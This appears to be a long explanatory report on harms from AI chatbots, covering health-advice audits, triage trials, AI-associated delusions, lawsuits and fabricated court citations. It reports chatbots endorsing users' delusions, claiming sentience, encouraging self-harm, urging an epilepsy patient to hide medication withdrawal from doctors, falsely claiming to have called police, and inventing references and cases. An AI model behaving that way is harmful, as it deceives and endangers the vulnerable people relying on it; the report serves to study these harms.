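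A chatbot could also state its doubt in the answer itself. *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim and colleagues, 2024) found that when an AI search tool introduced medical answers with phrases like the one in the title, people agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly. Expressing doubt can help only if the model does so mainly when it is likely to be wrong, but models' stated confidence is often unreliable.

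Rewards and quick feedback helped people notice errors in Shaw and Nave's third experiment. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for people without rewards or feedback. Yet they solved only 46 percent of the puzzles where the chatbot was set to give a wrong answer, compared with 64 percent of those they worked on alone. Ordinary users rarely get feedback this quickly, and someone who asks about a pension or a rash may not find out for years, or ever, whether the answer was right.

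Checking an answer against evidence is more practical, but the check has to be accurate. Liao and Sundar knew which answers were false because they had supplied the answers themselves. A commercial verification tool would have to find and interpret the evidence, and models with web search still make claims that their sources don't support. A tool that confirms a false answer could leave the reader more confident in it.

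## What harm does false health advice cause?

In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults, 34 percent said they used chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). The most common reason was speed, cited by 28 percent of all adults. A quarter wanted to find out what was causing their symptoms, 20 percent wanted help with lab results, 18 percent had questions they felt uncomfortable talking about, and 15 percent were deciding whether to see a doctor.

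A poll by the health research organization KFF (2026) found that 29 percent of adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17 percent two years earlier. In KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a fifth of the people who used AI for health gave concerns about affording or getting care as a major reason. But Pew found that chatbot use for health was more common among upper-income adults (48 percent) than lower-income adults (28 percent). A mediocre answer leaves someone worse off if they would otherwise have called a doctor, but it may help someone who would otherwise have relied on a stranger's forum post.

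In Pew's survey, 47 percent of users called the information extremely or very helpful, 48 percent called it somewhat helpful, and 5 percent found it unhelpful. These ratings don't measure whether the information was correct.

### Audits of health answers

In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller of Harbor-UCLA Medical Center and colleagues asked five chatbots 50 questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. The chatbots were Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok. Two experts rated the 250 answers. They called an answer problematic if following it without professional guidance could plausibly lead a lay reader to an ineffective treatment or to harm. They rated 49.6 percent of the answers problematic, including 19.6 percent that were highly problematic, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026).

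Tiller's team designed the questions to "strain" the models toward misinformation or bad advice, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, and acknowledges that this may have overstated the problem. One question, reported in The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope*, was how much raw milk to drink for health benefits, which assumes that there are some. People do ask questions like this, but the audit can't show that half of all health answers are problematic.

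The audit is more useful for showing where chatbots go wrong. Open-ended questions, which usually asked for a list, produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. A list gives a model several chances to include something ineffective or dangerous, whereas a closed question often has one correct answer that agrees with the scientific consensus. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition. They refused only two of the 250 questions and rarely added caveats.

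The systems tested were also old. PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* lists the ChatGPT version as 3.5, which dates from November 2022. Researchers have since tested newer systems, usually on one condition at a time, with mixed results. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* covers 44 answers about a wrist injury. Reviewers found an inaccurate or misleading statement in eight of them, four from Microsoft's Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash, and none in the answers from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity. They judged none of the 44 answers potentially harmful.

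Diet advice seems to be riskier. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses* reports potentially harmful content from all five chatbots tested, in a set of 290 answers to questions about vegetarian and vegan nutrition. The paper suggests that the main difficulty is recognizing when an ordinary diet question has become a medical one, which can happen if the person asking is pregnant or already short of a nutrient.

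No company's chatbots are consistently the safest. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* tested five chatbots in April 2026 and found that Gemini had the best overall profile. Gemini's Flash model, however, had done worse than ChatGPT on the wrist injury. Chatbots also still invent references. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* reports that between 18 and 50 percent of ChatGPT's references on this skin condition were fabricated. Claude largely avoided the problem by giving no specific references for 70 percent of the questions.

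The rosacea paper also cites a study by Draelos and co-authors that used patients' medical questions. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 5 percent for Claude to 13 percent for GPT-4o and Llama. Those models are now old too, but the questions were probably closer than Tiller's to what people ask.

### What people do with a chatbot's help

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of what people decide after consulting a chatbot. The trial was led from Oxford and included 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read a description of a medical problem and imagined having it at home. They then chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

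Three doctors had written ten such cases and agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (which searches the web), or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site, most often the National Health Service (NHS) website. Each group supplied 600 responses.

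The models did well, at least at naming medical conditions, when the researchers gave them the full description, but they did worse when participants described the problem.

| Model | Chose the right level of care, given the full case | Named a relevant condition, given the full case | Mentioned a relevant condition in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
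| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The participants did even worse, naming a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of their final answers with any of the three models. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, so if a third of the chatbot users succeeded, about 47 percent of the control group did. The groups didn't differ significantly in judging the level of care needed, and about 43 percent of all responses were right. People tended to underestimate how serious the problem was, with or without a chatbot.

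Some of the loss occurred because the models lacked information they needed. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that the participant's first message left out such information in 16. In seven of those 16, the participant supplied more symptoms later. A doctor would normally ask for the missing details, since patients often don't know which symptoms matter. Some participants also asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which limited how useful the model's reply could be.

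The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, the model recommended an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number to someone in Britain.

Even when a model made a correct suggestion, participants often left it out of their final answers. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34 percent of them were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 39 percent of those were relevant, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking the good suggestions. Two participants seem to have judged the suggestions by how humanlike the model was, and one explained that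 "the AI seemed pretty confident".

The trial is good evidence that these chatbots were no better than what people in Britain already use, and worse at helping them understand what might be wrong. But the control group had free access to the NHS website, and the comparison could turn out differently in a country with nothing similar. Participants were also reading about symptoms rather than feeling them, and they faced no consequences for a wrong decision.

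The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. More medical knowledge probably won't be enough, because the old models could already name a relevant condition about 95 percent of the time. It matters more whether newer models are better at drawing out missing details and making the right advice stand out, which standard tests don't measure. Models sometimes scored above 80 percent on medical licensing exam questions about conditions for which participants scored below 20 percent. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with patients simulated by GPT-4o. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, far more often than the real people did, and their results didn't predict which cases people would find difficult.

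### The man who replaced salt with bromide

The best-documented injury involves an AI answer that may have contained no false statements. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old American who went to an emergency department because he believed his neighbor was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric history and at first reported taking no medicines or supplements. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily.

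The man's blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per liter, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. Bromide poisoning, or bromism, can cause psychosis. It was common in the early 20th century, when many over-the-counter sedatives contained bromide. The man's delusions were caused by the bromide, not by anything in his conversation with a chatbot. He recovered over three weeks of treatment.

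Once he was well enough, he explained that he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and noticed that the advice he found dealt only with reducing sodium. He had studied nutrition in college, so he decided to try removing chloride from his diet. He consulted ChatGPT and recalled reading in its response that bromide can replace chloride. He then bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months.

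The doctors never saw the conversation, so nobody can verify what he asked or what ChatGPT replied. Based on the dates, they think he used version 3.5 or 4. When they asked version 3.5 what could replace chloride, its suggestions included bromide. The reply included a statement that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

Bromide is chemically similar to chloride and can replace it for some purposes, such as cleaning, so ChatGPT's suggestion was reasonable as chemistry but dangerous as dietary advice. A doctor would presumably have asked what the man wanted the substitute for. The case report can't establish whether he told ChatGPT about his diet, the one fact that made its answer dangerous. If he did, the answer was much worse than if he didn't. The man also contributed to the outcome by designing the experiment himself and continuing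 it for three months.

Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI responded by pointing to its terms, which say its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. That defense weakened five months later, when the company launched a consumer health tool called ChatGPT Health.

### Health errors in Google's AI Overviews

Many people get AI health advice without choosing to, because Google places AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its search results. In January 2026, the Guardian reported several errors in these summaries that experts considered dangerous. One summary advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Experts told the newspaper that this was the opposite of the right advice and might increase patients' risk of dying, according to *Google AI Overviews put people at risk of harm* (2026), by the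 news agency Report.

Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation* (2026) explains that other summaries gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without accounting for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. A reader with serious liver disease could have compared their results with the wrong range and concluded that they were healthy. Search Engine Journal reports that another summary listed the Pap test as a test for vaginal cancer. The test checks for signs of cervical cancer, so a woman with a normal result might wrongly dismiss symptoms of vaginal cancer.

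Google replied that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots" and that, as far as it could tell, the summaries linked to reputable sources and recommended expert advice. It said the vast majority of Overviews were accurate, and that they were about as accurate as featured snippets, the web page passages it has shown above search results for more than a decade. It then removed Overviews from some of the liver-test searches but declined to discuss individual removals. Gregory reported separately, in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, that the company was downplaying warnings that its medical advice may be wrong.

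The Guardian's examples don't establish an error rate, since the newspaper went looking for errors after health charities and professionals raised concerns. Google's "vast majority" isn't a rate either. A more systematic study, *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), examined 1,508 real searches about baby care and pregnancy. Health and wellness sites were the main sources for both AI Overviews and featured snippets, but the snippets linked to commercial sites more often. The researchers concluded that AI-generated health information needs stronger quality controls, so matching featured snippets may be a low standard.

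*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) separates three questions that Google conflates in its reply: whether the source is good, whether the summary is faithful to it, and whether the summary is accurate by doctors' standards. The researchers have concerns about all three, but also think Overviews could make health information much more accessible.

### Missed emergencies

The most dangerous error is usually false reassurance, because some conditions can kill within hours. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined whether OpenAI's health tool could judge how soon a patient needs care, which doctors call triage. The test used 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations. In 52 percent of the emergencies, the tool recommended care that was not urgent enough.

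The tool recognized classic emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions. It was less reliable on conditions such as diabetic ketoacidosis (a life-threatening complication of diabetes) and impending respiratory failure, for which it advised an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours. In borderline cases, its recommendations shifted, mostly toward less urgent care, when the description included friends or relatives playing down the symptoms. Messages directing suicidal users to crisis support appeared more often when users described no specific method than when they described one, although a specific method generally suggests greater danger.

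The 960 responses come from only 60 underlying cases, and the 52 percent comes from the smaller number that were emergencies. A different selection of cases could give a quite different result. For example, *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports that six models chose the right level of urgency 89 percent of the time and generally recognized emergencies well. Half of that study's 50 cases were emergencies, so a model that sent everyone to hospital would have scored 50 percent.

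Some AI tools already help decide how urgently patients need to be seen. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review of studies of such tools, reports that they assigned too little urgency at rates from 2 to 17 percent. The rates vary partly because the studies defined insufficient urgency differently. None of the studies reported a serious injury attributable to the AI. This is somewhat reassuring about systems that health services have adapted for triage, but much less so about a general chatbot that someone consults alone.

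Overly cautious advice also causes harm. In the same review, between 8 and 29 percent of assessments recommended more urgent care than necessary. In one study, 60 percent of people who received such advice intended to follow it. An unnecessary hospital visit is usually better than a missed emergency, but it takes up the patient's time and may delay treatment for someone else.

### Evidence that health advice from AI helps

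A chatbot can explain a lab report at any hour, in plain language and often for free. *Unveiling the Potential of Large Language Models in Transforming Chronic Disease Management*, a review of earlier studies, found that people could understand the models' health advice more easily than web pages or material written by humans. But Tiller's team rated the answers in their audit at a college-graduate reading level. Both findings can be true, because medical web pages are often hard to read. In the wrist-injury study, ChatGPT 5.5's answers scored at about an eighth-grade level on one measure and Gemini 3.5 Flash's at about an eleventh-grade level, both above the sixth-grade standard for patient information.

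Clinicians may benefit less than the models' test scores suggest. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors who used a language model did only marginally better at diagnosis than doctors who didn't, and both groups did worse than the model alone. In another study, AI didn't improve radiologists' reading of chest X-rays. Doctors, like the trial's participants, seem to have trouble using good suggestions. However, one study in the triage review found that a tool shortened patients' wait for appropriate care during the surge of COVID-19 cases.

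To measure whether advice makes patients healthier, researchers have to follow them over time. *Scoping Review of Chatbot‐Based Approaches to Cancer Patient Education* lists one trial designed to do this. Tawfik and co-authors in Egypt randomly assigned 150 women with breast cancer to the chatbot ChemoFreeBot, education from nurses, or usual care, and measured the women's self-care and chemotherapy side effects. ChemoFreeBot answered questions from a knowledge base its developers had built for this purpose, so even a very good result would be weak evidence about ChatGPT.

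The right comparison also varies from person to person. The Oxford trial compared chatbots with people's usual sources and had no group without any help, so it didn't measure how much a chatbot helps someone who would otherwise do nothing, such as a person too embarrassed to ask a doctor about a symptom. A chatbot that is right most of the time could help that person a lot, provided it identifies when they need a doctor.

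### Why nobody knows how many people are injured

Researchers have documented wrong answers, poor decisions about written cases, and individual injuries such as the bromide poisoning, but nobody has measured how often false health advice from AI injures people across the population. Pew's 34 percent comes to about 90 million of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States. The published evidence is too limited to estimate what share of them such advice has seriously injured.

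Menczer (2026) points out in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that when AI advice causes harm, no record exists outside the company's platform, users have no channel for reporting it, and independent researchers can't measure the consequences. A hospital may record that a patient arrived late with a serious infection without learning that a chatbot had advised the patient to wait. The doctors in the bromide case heard about ChatGPT only after their patient had recovered enough to tell them.

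Counting injuries would be a first step, but it wouldn't measure the net effect of chatbots, because some of the injured people would have found equally bad advice through a search engine, and a chatbot may have sent other people to hospital in time. Estimating that effect would require comparing similar people who did and didn't use chatbots, ideally with access to their conversations. Menczer recommends voluntary and regulatory measures to make the harm visible and assign responsibility for it. The doctors who treated the bromide patient suggest considering AI when asking patients where they get their health information, which clinics could start doing immediately.

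## Do chatbots reinforce delusions?

A delusion may grow over thousands of messages with a chatbot, while a wrong answer about a blood test can do harm in one exchange. Psychiatrists define a delusion as a belief that stays fixed despite evidence against it. Delusions are a main symptom of psychosis, a state in which someone loses touch with reality. Since 2025, doctors, journalists and lawyers have described people whose delusions developed during long conversations with chatbots. The press calls this "AI psychosis", which isn't a recognized diagnosis. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) uses "AI-associated psychosis" instead, because nobody has established that chatbots cause the illness.

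### How a falsehood grows over a long conversation

A language model writes each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. Suppose a man tells a sycophantic chatbot that he may have found a way to travel faster than light, and it replies that the idea is promising and adds an equation. When he writes again, the model continues a text that contains his claim, the praise and the equation, so a reply that treats the discovery as real fits that text better than one that questions it. The man has now been told twice by an apparent expert that he is right, and he is more certain when he writes his next message.

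Rodriguez, Hansen and co-authors at the University of Arizona tested a simple version of this process in a 2026 paper in *Scientific Reports*. They wrote 100 false statements, such as "a square has five sides", and repeated them to models up to 50 times in one conversation. GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of the statements at first but accepted 18 after 50 repetitions, Financial Express reports. Newer models did this far less often. Across the seven models, the rate of affirming false statements ranged from 12.3 percent for GPT-3.5 to about 0.08 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All seven did worse on obscure topics, according to Kelley's *Study*, a university news article.

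These models are old by now, and the newest, DeepSeek-R1, came out in January 2025. The test also repeated one sentence, whereas a person with a delusion adds new details and feelings for the model to elaborate on. But four of the models corrected every faulty reply when the researchers showed it to them in a new conversation, which suggests that the earlier conversation, not a lack of knowledge, had caused those errors.

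Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for the same process in real conversations. They used chat logs from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots, and had a language model mark which messages endorsed a delusion. The chatbots endorsed one in 28.6 percent of their messages and the users in 15.3 percent. The researchers then estimated how much each delusional message raised the odds that later messages would be delusional too.

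Users influenced the chatbots strongly but briefly, while the chatbots influenced users more weakly but for longer. The largest cumulative effect was of the chatbots' earlier messages on their own later ones. The influence of one such message halved in about 2.5 of the chatbot's turns, so if a chatbot endorsed the delusion on every turn, the combined influence would build up to about four times that of a single message. On average, a chatbot's earlier messages roughly tripled the odds that its next one would be delusional.

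A statistical model in which chatbots echoed users without influencing them fit the logs much worse. This is evidence of a feedback loop but not proof, because the logs might look similar if a user was becoming manic for some other reason, such as lack of sleep.

### Patients, reports and chat logs

Case reports contain the most medical detail, but they often include a possible cause other than the chatbot. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s whose doctors attributed his psychosis to drugs. A chatbot appeared to confirm his delusions and contradicted medical advice. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old whom doctors had already diagnosed with psychosis. He improved little in six weeks of treatment and came to spend most evenings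 alone with a chatbot.

Aquilina's *Digital Echo Chambers* (2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who believed she had special powers and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents found thousands of chatbot messages from the previous three months. The chatbot had falsely told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and had suggested she had supernatural powers. But she had gone a week without sleep and had a mild fever, so a physical illness may have contributed.

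Which cases appear in larger collections depends heavily on how researchers looked for them. Olsen and co-authors searched a large sample of psychiatric notes and found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed their mental health. This method doesn't require patients to come forward, but it misses anyone whose psychiatrist never asked about chatbots.

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 185 reports submitted to the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel AI has harmed them. Ninety-five came from the people affected and 90 from relatives, partners and others. Clinicians judged that 102 described delusions, most often a belief that the AI was conscious. In 50 of those 102, the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. The true share could be higher, since many accounts were brief and the form for relatives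 didn't ask about validation. More than half of the 185 reports mentioned social isolation, a third mentioned a relationship breakdown, and four mentioned a death by suicide.

Nobody verified these reports, and people who join a support group for AI harm are likely to blame AI. The clinicians also agreed only moderately on which accounts described delusions. Morrin and another author receive OpenAI funding for unrelated research, and the head of the Human Line Project is a co-author, so the team has ties to both sides. The team presents the results as an early warning, not an estimate of how common the problem is.

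*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 users, collected through a survey, the Human Line Project and journalists. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5 percent of their messages, and portrayed themselves as sentient in 21.2 percent. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after romantic messages, but people who were already absorbed may have written more such messages.

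The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help after 56.4 percent of the 69 messages expressing suicidal thoughts, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9 percent. For messages about violence toward others, the paper gives conflicting figures, 17 and 33 percent, for how often the chatbots encouraged it. Most of the messages the researchers could trace to a model came from GPT-4o. The researchers also left out logs without signs of delusion, so their percentages describe severe cases. The study of 1.5 million Claude conversations found that such cases are much rarer in ordinary use.

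### OpenAI's estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives the company's own estimates for ChatGPT, as shares of users. The table converts these shares into numbers of people, first for the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had then, and then for the 1.2 billion it had in December 2026. The last column assumes the shares haven't changed, but they may well have, because OpenAI has since replaced the models.

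| Possible sign in a user's messages | Share of weekly users | At 800 million users | At 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

OpenAI wrote definitions of these signs, had outside clinicians review them, and used a system that flags matching conversations. It warned that the estimates might change substantially and that rare events are hard to count. The psychosis figure is 7 users in 10,000. If the system wrongly flagged only 5 in every 10,000 healthy users, most of those 7 would be false positives. The system could also miss people who are unwell but write nothing unusual.

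The estimates count people who show signs of illness, whatever the cause. They don't measure how many people ChatGPT made ill or how many received a harmful reply. Someone in a manic episode may be asking ChatGPT about physics or a business plan, so Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* may be wrong to describe the 560,000 as people turning to it for mental health help.

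### How newer models answer delusional users

OpenAI also reported that an updated GPT-5 gave a desirable reply in 92 percent of a set of difficult mental health conversations, up from 27 percent for the version released that August. Clinicians who compared it with GPT-4o found a smaller improvement, with 39 percent fewer undesirable replies. OpenAI chose the conversations and defined which replies were desirable, so an independent test is more convincing.

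In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed passages from 18 real users' chat logs to newer models. Each model received the original conversation up to one of the user's messages and wrote the next reply. Another language model, GPT-5.1, then judged whether the reply contained delusional content, such as endorsing the user's delusion or claiming to be sentient.

| Source of the replies | Share with delusional content |
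|---|---|
| Chatbots in the original conversations | 86.2% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 50.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |

The researchers had selected passages where the original chatbot behaved badly, so almost any new reply would look better. Even GPT-4o scored much lower on the replay than the original chatbots, most of which were GPT-4o. The fairest measure of OpenAI's progress is therefore the fall from 50.3 to 15.6 percent, which is still large. GPT-4 Turbo did better than the later GPT-4o, so newer models haven't always been safer.

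Longer conversations made some replies worse. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate at which chatbots failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent. Because the user's messages were fixed in advance, the replay can't show whether a better reply would have calmed the person or sent them to another chatbot.

### False claims to have called for help

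Chatbots can also mislead people in danger about what the chatbots can do. Lee (2026), in *Protective Capacity Hallucination*, tested whether models claim to take protective actions they can't perform, such as calling the police. Eight models played assistants at places such as a water park, a bar and a library, without being told what they could and couldn't do. Each model went through each of 17 situations 100 times, for 13,600 sessions in all.

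False claims were most common when several people were arguing in front of the assistant. In a dispute at the water park that began with unwanted sexual contact, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash claimed such powers in all 100 sessions and Grok 4.5 in 98. GPT-5.6 never claimed them in that dispute, but it did in 73 sessions about a disputed spot by the pool. When one person described violence by a partner, none of the eight models made a false claim, and they mentioned a crisis line in 76 to 100 percent of sessions. Lee attributes this to safety training that covers partner violence but not fights at a water park. When both partners took part, however, two models made false claims in up to 40 percent of sessions.

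Lee's definition is strict enough to count an offer to help contact the venue's management, which a real assistant with the right software could do. The sessions were role-plays, so they don't show how often ordinary users encounter such claims. But a false statement that the police are coming is particularly dangerous, because someone who believes it may not call them.

### The lawsuits

Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI as of December 1. In 2025, Matt and Maria Raine brought one of the best known, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to take his own life. OpenAI denied this and at least partly blamed Adam's "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of ChatGPT. Another suit concerns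 Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. It alleges that ChatGPT intensified his mental health crisis and failed to direct him to professional help.

Newer suits make similar allegations. According to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026), the Lebanese family's complaint alleges that ChatGPT, unprompted, drew 15-year-old Mathias Habib into conversations that convinced him life was suffering. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who sued at the same time, say months of manipulation by ChatGPT left them with psychosis. A California man with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT deepened delusions he had shared with it (Berg, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, 2026).

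The death of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, involves medical advice rather than delusions. Her parents allege that GPT-4o planned her withdrawal from seizure medication without a doctor's approval and urged her to hide it from her doctors. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it had since discontinued the model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer app the day after she died.

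Survivors and families of victims of a February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, accuse OpenAI of failing to warn the police. The company's systems had flagged the alleged shooter's account eight months earlier, and OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI disputes the plaintiffs' account of its internal decisions and has asked the court to dismiss the first seven suits, arguing that British Columbia is a better place to hear them, according to WYSO's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

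Coverage of these cases contains allegations and denials but no court finding that ChatGPT caused a death or psychosis. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* treats it as an open question whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. Chat logs quoted in a complaint are good evidence of what a chatbot wrote, but the plaintiffs' lawyers choose the passages, and no one can tell from a log what the person would have done without the chatbot.

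### Does the chatbot cause the illness?

Becoming unwell may lead people to use chatbots more. Someone in a manic episode sleeps little and may message a chatbot all night, and someone afraid of their family may confide in a chatbot instead. In the Human Line Project reports, 55 percent of the people writing about themselves mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis. Mehta and colleagues add that television and radio have long shaped the content of delusions without necessarily causing them.

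The timing is weak evidence that chatbots do contribute to delusions. Among people who reported durations, the median was 12 months of chatbot use and 4 months of symptoms, so many had probably started using chatbots before they became ill. Harm also began most often in the second and third quarters of 2025, around the time of OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update and the introduction of memory across chats. Morrin and colleagues point out that growing use of chatbots could also explain why harm began most often in that period.

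The known cases may make the problem look more common and more severe than it is, because newspapers report the most dramatic ones and people who felt better after talking to a chatbot have no reason to join a support group for AI harm. Moore and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which a generative AI chatbot reduced symptoms in American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders. The comparison group was on a waiting list, which makes a benefit easier to show, and the result doesn't carry over to people with delusions.

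In the logs, chatbots endorsed and elaborated delusions, sometimes for months. This plausibly made some people worse, since a psychiatrist would worry about a patient whose friend agreed with every delusion. There is much weaker evidence that chatbots cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well, and nobody knows how often either harm occurs.

Mehta and colleagues note that assigning vulnerable people to a sycophantic chatbot would be unethical. With users' consent, a company could instead introduce a new safeguard for a random half of them first and compare the two groups' later hospital admissions. Signs of illness in the chats would be a poor measure, because the safeguard could change what people write. If 7 in 10,000 users had a psychiatric emergency during the trial, detecting a 20 percent reduction would take about half a million people in each group. Each group would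 be enormous for a hospital study but less than a tenth of a percent of ChatGPT's users.

Such a trial would show whether safer replies prevent harm, but not whether illness or heavy use comes first. To find that out, researchers could recruit people at high risk of psychosis before they become ill and record their sleep, symptoms and chatbot conversations every week. If symptoms usually worsened before chatbot use increased, it would be more likely that illness leads to heavy use than the reverse. If delusions grew mainly after the chatbot had endorsed them, and less in people with similar symptoms whose chatbot had questioned them, there would be much stronger evidence that the chatbot contributed.

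## What have invented facts done to courts, research and reputations?

Anyone with a good legal database can check whether a case cited in a brief exists, and judges often describe invented cases in their written decisions. Invented research papers and software packages are nearly as easy to check. Because it is harder to show that a chatbot caused someone's delusion, these fabrications are some of the best evidence of the harm invented facts do. Much of that harm is to people who never consulted a chatbot.

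### From chatbot to court filing

American lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions. Each citation follows a fixed pattern, with the names of the parties, a volume and page number, the court and the year. A language model that has learned this pattern can produce a convincing citation to a case that doesn't exist, just as it can make up a plausible birthday for a stranger.

In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers for a man suing an airline over an injury used ChatGPT for research because, they said, their subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. Their brief cited at least six decisions that didn't exist, including "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines". When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned these cases, Mata's lawyers stood by them and filed supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel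 fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had defended the fakes instead of correcting them. He also made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion, according to Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such decisions.

Lawyers were still making similar mistakes three years later. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer who had Claude write a brief. A law clerk caught invented quotations in the first draft, so the lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. found seven quotations that were missing from the cited decisions or misrepresented them. He fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, but still granted part of the motion.

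### What the case count measures

Charlotin's database listed 1,455 cases worldwide in May 2026 and 2,184 on October 10. The United States accounted for 1,492 of the October total, according to Vaquill AI, a legal data company that analyzed the entries. People representing themselves made the filings in 885 of the American cases, and lawyers made them in 587. The number involving American lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

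Many of the 2,184 entries record only a warning, and 116 of the 587 American lawyer cases list a professional sanction. When courts ordered a payment, the median was $3,000. The largest was $110,204, but such totals can include the opponent's legal fees as well as fines.

The database includes only cases that somebody caught and a court then discussed, so it misses fake citations that nobody checked or that a judge noticed but ignored. Its growth could reflect more invented cases, more people using chatbots to write filings, or more judges and opponents who know what to look for. Publicity about the database can also increase its count, because contributors send cases in. The total can't be turned into an error rate because nobody knows how many filings involve AI. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) points out that the known cases are a tiny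 share of American litigation.

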